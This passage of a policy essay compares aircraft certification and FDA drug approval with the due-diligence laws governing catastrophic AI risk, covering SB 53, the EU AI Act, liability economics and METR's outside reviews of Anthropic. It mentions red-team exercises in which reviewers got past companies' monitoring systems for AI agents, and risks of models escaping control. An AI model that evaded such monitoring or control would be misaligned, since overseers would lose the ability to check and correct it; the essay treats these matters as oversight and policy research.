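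The accident raised doubts about the regulator as well as the factory. In *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the DOT Office of Inspector General judged those processes "not effective". Among other weaknesses, the FAA did not require its inspectors to review the checks meant to show that a factory can make a new part correctly, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024).

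The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated unit for three years in May 2025. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. The agency reported that its findings and Boeing's were comparable over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates. By then the production cap had risen to 47 a month, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

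Alternating weeks were a sensible test because they gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that the company's powers depended on the outcome. The FAA will therefore need to keep checking Boeing's work, as the colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors' work, and it says it will continue its inspections and audits.

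The returned power covers the final check on each finished aircraft, so it would not have let Boeing approve MCAS. It matters more for faults like the missing bolts. In November 2026 the inspector general announced a new audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026).

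### How much of aviation's safety comes from certification

Flying is extremely safe. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is about one fatal accident per 12 million hours of flying. Longer periods are more informative, because a single crash can sharply raise a year's death toll. An Air India crash in June 2025, for example, killed 260 people. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

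Certification deserves part of the credit. Aircraft can survive the loss of an engine, a computer or a hydraulic system because the rules ban designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. But Barnett also found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times that in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same certified designs, so most of that gap must come from other factors, such as training, maintenance, air traffic control and national oversight.

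Much of the improvement has also come from studying accidents and near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks before, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The FAA then required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and in 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from crews at every airline.

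## How drugs are approved

A new aircraft carries no passengers until the FAA has certified it, but a new drug has to be given to people to find out whether it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore controls human trials of drugs as well as their sale. Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness in 1962, each time after a drug disaster.

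### Permission before the first volunteer

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The trial may go ahead unless the FDA blocks it within 30 days. An ethics committee must also approve the plan, and participants must agree to take part.

| Stage | People who take the drug | What the company learns |
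|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug shows signs of working, and at what dose |
| Phase 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works, and its more common side effects |
| After approval | Possibly millions | Rare and slow harms |

The FDA can halt the trials at any point. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so most failures affect no more than a few thousand people.

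A British trial in 2006 shows why early stages are kept small and how they can still go wrong. Doctors in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure but survived. The small first stage kept the drug from hurting hundreds of patients, but the doctors had dosed the men minutes apart, before the first could show a reaction. Regulators now expect a gap between the first participants' doses. How to choose the first dose is still under discussion, and the FDA issued draft advice on it in June 2026, according to AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026).

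Exposing people to a drug in stages limits harm because the drug hurts only those who take it. Mark and Scher see the FDA's staged process as a model for controlling AI development, but it would protect people less from an AI system that could do damage outside its test.

After phase 3, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. This time it must wait for the FDA's approval and can't proceed just because the agency hasn't objected. The company submits its trial data, and FDA statisticians often rerun the analyses. Inspectors can visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. A standard review takes about ten months once the FDA has accepted the application, and a priority review takes about six.

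The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which the label lists along with doses and warnings. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses. Once the drug is on sale, the company must pass on reports of side effects to the FDA, which can change the label, restrict sales or withdraw approval.

### "Substantial evidence"

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". According to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a trial has to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Researchers usually do this by randomly assigning patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, often without telling patients or doctors who got which.

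A useless drug can look good by luck. By convention, a trial succeeds only if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials. The chance of a useless drug passing both is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

The chance that an approved drug is useless is different, because it also depends on how many of the drugs that companies test are useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

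| | One trial required | Two trials required |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 90 | 81 |
| Useless drugs that pass | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Useless drugs as a share of those that pass | 20% | 0.7% |

The second trial removes almost all the useless drugs, but it rejects nine that work. It also takes time and money. Prasad and Makary (2026) cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single late-stage trial in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

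The 1-in-1,600 figure is right only if the two trials' errors are independent. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment or rely on the same misleading measurement, they can both be wrong for the same reason.

The figure also concerns only whether the drug has an effect, and a large trial can detect a benefit too small to matter to patients. Safety has no equivalent threshold. FDA officials weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, and want a larger or more certain benefit from a more dangerous drug.

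Trials are especially likely to miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the calculation used earlier for aircraft rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. The drug could still cause up to 10,000 cases among ten million users. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, many of whom will take the drug once it is on sale.

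### Bad drugs approved, good drugs delayed

Requiring more evidence keeps bad drugs off the market but delays good ones. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the American free-market organisation FEE, argues that the FDA's incentives favour delay because newspapers write about patients killed by a bad drug but not about the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for a good one.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure both kinds of harm. About 42 new drug substances a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, after the law on effectiveness. Peltzman's model, based on the earlier years, predicted that the number would have stayed near its old level without the law. To test whether the missing drugs might have been worthless, he checked whether doctors and patients used to abandon new drugs after trying them. He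 found little sign of this, and concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had one too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain and attributed only part of the American decline to regulation. Sales are also a poor guide to whether a drug works, since many patients recover anyway and credit the drug. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had entered the market before 1962, it judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Peltzman was probably right that the law kept some useful drugs from patients, but his estimate of the net cost relies on buyers being able to tell whether a drug works without controlled trials.

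### A different threshold for each disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strong the evidence for a drug should be if the aim is to do the least harm on average. It finds that for pancreatic cancer, the FDA should accept a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of approving a drug if it is ineffective, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, the paper's best threshold is 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than usual.

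An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. It measures harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. The side effects of a useless drug cost each patient 0.07 on average. Missing out on an effective drug costs a patient as much as the disease does, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Half of the drugs tested are assumed to work. The average harm per patient from wrong decisions is then:

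½ × (chance of approving a useless drug) × 0.07 + ½ × (chance of rejecting an effective drug) × (severity of the disease)

One example compares the usual threshold with the best one for a pancreatic cancer trial with 1,027 patients in each group, the best size in the 2015 version.

| | 2.5% threshold | 27.9% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Chance of rejecting an effective drug | 19% | 1.2% |
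| Average harm per patient | 0.069 | 0.014 |

The looser threshold cuts the average harm by about four-fifths. The full calculation also includes harm to people in the trial and the delay for everyone else, which together determine how large the trial should be. Other diseases fall in between, with best thresholds of 16.6% for liver cirrhosis, about 5% for Alzheimer's disease and 1.3% for diabetes.

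These numbers are good evidence against using one threshold for everything, but their exact values are less reliable, because the method assumes every drug has the same side effects and ignores what patients and insurers pay for useless ones. A looser rule would also change which drugs companies test. If more than a quarter of useless drugs could win approval, testing unpromising ones would become profitable, and far fewer than half of the drugs tested might work.

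The calculation is possible because the harm from a wrong approval is limited and can be estimated from medical records. The 2015 version counts about 22,700 Americans with pancreatic cancer. It treats the harm to each of them from approving a useless drug as 0.07 of a death, so the total harm equals about 1,600 deaths. Minimising average harm also makes sense for an agency that decides on dozens of drugs a year, since it can make up for one mistake with later decisions.

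Suppose a product also had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people. That would add 100,000 expected deaths, far more than the 1,600. If the chance were one in 100 million, it would add only ten. The best threshold would therefore depend almost entirely on a probability that no trial could measure, and there might be no later decisions to make up for a disaster on that scale. Catastrophic AI risk looks much more like this case than like the pancreatic cancer case.

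### Vioxx

In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by the American company Merck. It was easier on the stomach than older drugs. Around 5,000 people had taken it in trials, many for only a few months.

A larger trial in 2000 compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. Twenty people on Vioxx had heart attacks, against four on naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. Merck and the FDA took until April 2002 to agree on a new label describing the result.

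The answer came from a trial that tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. In the trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

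Doctors' reports of side effects were unlikely to reveal the problem. Such reports work best when a drug causes an unusual illness, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller.

Merck had to show that Vioxx was safe enough before selling it, but once the FDA had approved it, the drug stayed on sale until somebody showed that it was harmful. The FDA had to negotiate for new safety trials and label changes because it could not order them. Congress gave it both powers in 2007. A licensing system that requires no further evidence after granting a licence leaves the public in much the same position as due diligence does.

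### Approval on substitute measures

A trial can take years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer. Companies sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour size or cholesterol, which they expect to predict the real benefit. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases, based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial while it sells the drug.

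Sometimes this works extremely well. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell enough to show up in national statistics.

A drug can improve a surrogate measure and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but when researchers ran a large trial of two of them, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

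Accelerated approval also depends on someone withdrawing the drug if the later trial fails. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the follow-up trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawal and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. Harvard researchers who followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years reported in 2024 that 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. Some of the others may well help patients, but nobody had shown it. A 2022 law lets the FDA require the confirming trial to be under way before it grants approval, and makes withdrawal faster.

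### Who pays for the review

Since 1992 companies have paid fees to the FDA when they apply. An application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million in the 2026 budget year, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In return, the agency commits to review deadlines. Reviews took around two years before the fees and now usually take about one.

Critics see a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The law on fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry. On the other hand, a company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't choose its reviewers. In that respect the system is closer to the central fund in the Gujarat experiment than to the arrangement in which plants hired their own auditors.

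There is better evidence about the effects of speed than about capture. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the result, and in any case rushed reviewers could make the same mistakes even if taxpayers paid for all the reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the same year that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000. On those figures the deadlines were clearly worth having, but the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of cutting review times further.

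### Faster reviews and fewer trials

The FDA tried a much bigger cut in review times in June 2025, when its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced priority vouchers meant to shorten reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The legal standard for approval stayed the same. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

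The vouchers also raised suspicions of favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance by lowering prices. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. McGovern says career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

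The change in the number of trials may last longer. In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief regulator of vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. They argued that scientists now understand how drugs work well enough to make a second trial unnecessary in most cases, and that two badly designed trials can give false assurance. They would still ask for more if a drug's mechanism was vague or the trial had a weakness.

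The June draft guidance, issued after Makary left, focuses on the single trial, supported by confirmatory evidence that could come from trials in a related disease or from similar drugs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft also makes the 2.5% threshold flexible. The FDA might accept weaker results where other evidence is strong, but 2.5% may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, as in the 1,000-drug example above.

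Makary has said that one trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. That is true if the trial is large enough, and the FDA could also require a result that a useless drug would match in only one of 1,600 trials. But the draft does not generally require this, and a single trial can't reveal a fault specific to its own hospitals or patients.

The move from two main trials to one is a smaller change than it sounds, since more than half of the 49 new medicines in 2020 reached the market with one, BioPharma Dive reported. According to AJMC, a medical journal's news site, the change will probably matter most for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial before. For diabetes, the best significance threshold is 1.3%, which lies between the 2.5% of one trial and the 0.06% of two. By that measure, the two-trial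 rule was too strict, and the one-trial rule will be slightly too loose unless the confirmatory evidence compensates.

None of this required Congress to change the law. "Substantial evidence", like the nuclear regulator's "adequate protection", leaves officials to decide how much is enough, so it matters a great deal who those officials are. Two agency sources told STAT that scientific staff had not been consulted on the press release about the one-trial policy, while Makary maintained that the staff supported the policy (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). In July 2026 the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from some of the policies that Makary had announced in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). At a hearing that month, Diana DeGette, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political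 appointees were making decisions "properly left to scientists" (DeGette 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). Outsiders may also find those decisions harder to check, because the FDA appears to have paused publication of the letters explaining why it turned a drug down (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

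## Due diligence applied to catastrophic AI risk

California, New York, Illinois and the EU now have binding rules on catastrophic AI risk, and all of them let the developer decide whether to release a model. In California, a frontier AI developer has to publish its risk assessment but can release the model at the same time, whereas a drug company has to wait for the FDA's decision.

### Four laws with one default

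The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It counts only harm that involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

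These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors, but the legislature did not set the thresholds or say how strong the safeguards should be. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at release. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Staff of the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach".

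SB 53 closely follows the steps of human-rights due diligence, from adopting a policy to assessing, acting and reporting, but it leaves out the remedy step.

New York and Illinois use the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill stricter than SB 53, as Goodwin (2025) recounts, and that bill contained a similar ban.

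Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds an annual audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to check that they comply with the law's framework requirements. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The law firm Cooley (2026) considers the audit requirement a significant change from self-reported compliance.

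The change may be smaller than it looks. An Illinois auditor could find that a developer followed its framework perfectly without checking whether the framework was any good. Outside certifiers in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also checked companies against codes that set no level of safety, and their checks made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. The developer also hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

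The EU's rules are the strictest of the four. Its Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one voluntary way to comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and normally have to use independent evaluators as well as their own. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, but don't need its approval. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself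 and order a company to withdraw it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who judges the risk before release | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
| Standard | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | A legal duty to reduce systemic risk, with acceptance criteria that the developer sets |
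| If nobody objects | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are very small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. The California Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million in late amendments. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. The state laws also do little for victims, since New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

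### A standard that the company writes

In most safety frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models against the threshold, and lists the safeguards it will apply to any model that crosses it. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can make them safe. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution could plausibly explain the increase.

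That is a fairly precise commitment, and SB 53 makes such commitments enforceable, because a company that ignores its published framework breaks the law. This answers the complaint that due diligence is only voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the attorney general can check whether it did, whereas a promise to test "where appropriate" leaves hardly anything to enforce.

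Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report in February. Revising a threshold can be a sensible response to new knowledge, and aviation regulators such as the FAA revise their guidance too. But unlike the FAA, an AI company sells the products its thresholds apply to.

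### Shavell's analysis of liability

Lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price give a company reason to do its due diligence well, but none of them can cost it more than everything it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares making people pay for harm afterwards with setting safety requirements in advance.

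Liability works better than regulation when companies know more than the government about their risks, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It is also cheaper to run, since courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when the company might escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm appears decades later or nobody can trace it to its source. Shavell concluded that many activities need both.

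Frontier AI developers do know more than governments about their models, which favours liability. But the possible harm is far larger than any developer could pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. A precaution costing $20 billion would halve the chance. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
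| Expected loss without the precaution | 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion | 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution | 0.5% × $10 trillion = $50 billion | 0.5% × $500 billion = $2.5 billion |
| Saving | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Saving minus the $20 billion cost | $30 billion gain | $17.5 billion loss |

The precaution is clearly worth taking, but a developer that considered only its own liability would refuse it. The developer would have to be worth $4 trillion before the precaution paid for itself, and only a handful of companies have ever been worth that much.

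The table's figures apply if the developer must pay for any harm it causes. Courts often use a negligence rule instead, under which a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. The precaution would then save the developer the full $5 billion, but it would still cost four times that.

A fine for skipping the precaution could change the developer's calculation, because an authority can impose it before any harm occurs. In the first version of the example, the developer would have to expect a fine of more than $17.5 billion, which is 17,500 times California's maximum. The authority would also need to know that the precaution existed and that a careful company would have taken it. Due diligence with penalties therefore works for this kind of risk only if the penalties are enormous and the authority understands the technology well.

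People who run AI companies have reasons for caution besides liability, including their own lives and consciences. These may matter more, but they vary from one company to another, and lawmakers can't rely on them.

### Harm that nobody can put right

The developer in the example could at least pay its victims $500 billion. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no court, no company and nobody to claim compensation. The duty to remedy harm regardless of fault, the strictest part of the Guiding Principles, would then have no effect, leaving only the obligation of conduct.

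Defenders of due diligence can point out that its severity test already puts the gravest and least remediable harms first. This is an advantage over liability. A developer that followed Principle 24 would address the risk of biological weapons before it addressed rude answers, even if the rude answers caused all of its lawsuits.

Ranking risks sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could spend its whole safety budget on the worst risk, reduce it from 2% to 1%, release the model, and still meet its due diligence obligations. The EU code adds an instruction to stop if the risk is unacceptable, but the developer decides what is unacceptable.

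### The company as its own judge

A developer that finds its model too dangerous to release loses revenue and perhaps its lead over its rivals. This can bias the assessment even if nobody lies, because the staff who choose which tests to run and how to interpret ambiguous scores may accept reassuring results more readily.

Anthropic's August report, which runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, is among the most detailed self-assessments any developer has published. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither above "low". The company raised one of them after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, automatic filters meant to catch dangerous material. It found and published its own mistake, as due diligence requires, but for most of a year it had underestimated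 the risk, and no outsider was in a position to correct it.

The main argument for accepting self-assessment anyway is that companies hold most of the expertise. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on this basis in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that governments could entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. They think the law should let companies design their own risk management, require them to disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies the means to verify that evidence. They also want California to become better able to evaluate models, and acknowledge that regulation should not end with SB 53.

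Independent expertise is scarce. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

### What METR could establish at Anthropic

The most thorough outside reviews so far come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. It does not charge Anthropic for them and raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Unlike most of the auditors described earlier, it therefore doesn't depend on the company's money, though it still needs the company to give it access.

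The terms of that access have varied. For its September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it.

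The third review was much more thorough. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration.

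This work revealed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it thought. In the public August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's own leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty about whether the speedup had reached two, the point at which Anthropic's threshold applied.

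METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both documents came out on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The review may have influenced that decision, although Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

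Outside reviewers can also catch weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it poor evidence about risk. It also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is what METR's staff found later that year.

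The November assessment also had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the information could speed up other developers. That is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, the public would not have known how much was missing.

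Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR could report this but could not require the check. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

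Even complete access would have left the main question open. According to Bot Mutiny, the best published measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, suggested that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's threshold of two lies well inside both ranges, so the reviewers couldn't say with confidence whether the company had crossed it. A public authority with the same data would have been equally unsure, but it could have put the burden of proof on Anthropic.

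An authority could also have read the redacted evidence in confidence, as the FDA reads companies' trade secrets. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggests that Congress should subpoena the full version.

Outsiders get firmer results from testing a particular safeguard than from reviewing a company's risk estimate. A second team can confirm a vulnerability in a monitoring system, but reviewers of an estimate can only judge whether the company's argument for it is sound. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

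All these reviews also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and the companies that most need an outside check are the least likely to invite one. In 2025, METR said of an earlier review that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

### Rivals set the standard of reasonable effort

An obligation of conduct needs a benchmark for reasonable effort, and the obvious one is what similar companies do. If every developer tests its models for four weeks before release, a developer that takes four weeks looks careful, whether or not four weeks is enough. One that takes six months may lose its customers to competitors, and may not make the world safer if those competitors release equally dangerous models in the meantime.

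Some developers' frameworks take account of how competitors behave. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the decision publicly. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. Brinsa reports that in September, when the company's models were improving at about twice their previous rate, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

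A company can believe, without hypocrisy, that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would achieve little. If companies believe this, due diligence by each one separately will produce less caution than they themselves think wise. A rule that applied to all of them could produce more caution, and it might even suit them.

Courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as the standard of care. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges and cargo in a storm off the American east coast. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 an appeals court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a judge could find every AI developer careless for omitting the same precaution, but that ruling might also come years after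 the harm.

### Consulting everyone

The Guiding Principles rely on the people at risk to tell a company what it has missed. This works well for a mine, where the villagers know which wells they drink from and can say what they would accept in return for the disturbance. But an AI catastrophe could affect anyone, including people who have never used AI.

When a company can't consult people directly, independent experts can help estimate how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority to decide how large a risk other people should bear for the sake of faster medical research or a company's profits. Surveys can help a little. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow, but not how much danger they would tolerate from its development.

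Elected legislatures are the usual way of consulting millions of people. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU considered catastrophic risk but largely let the companies decide how much of it is acceptable.

### Danger before release

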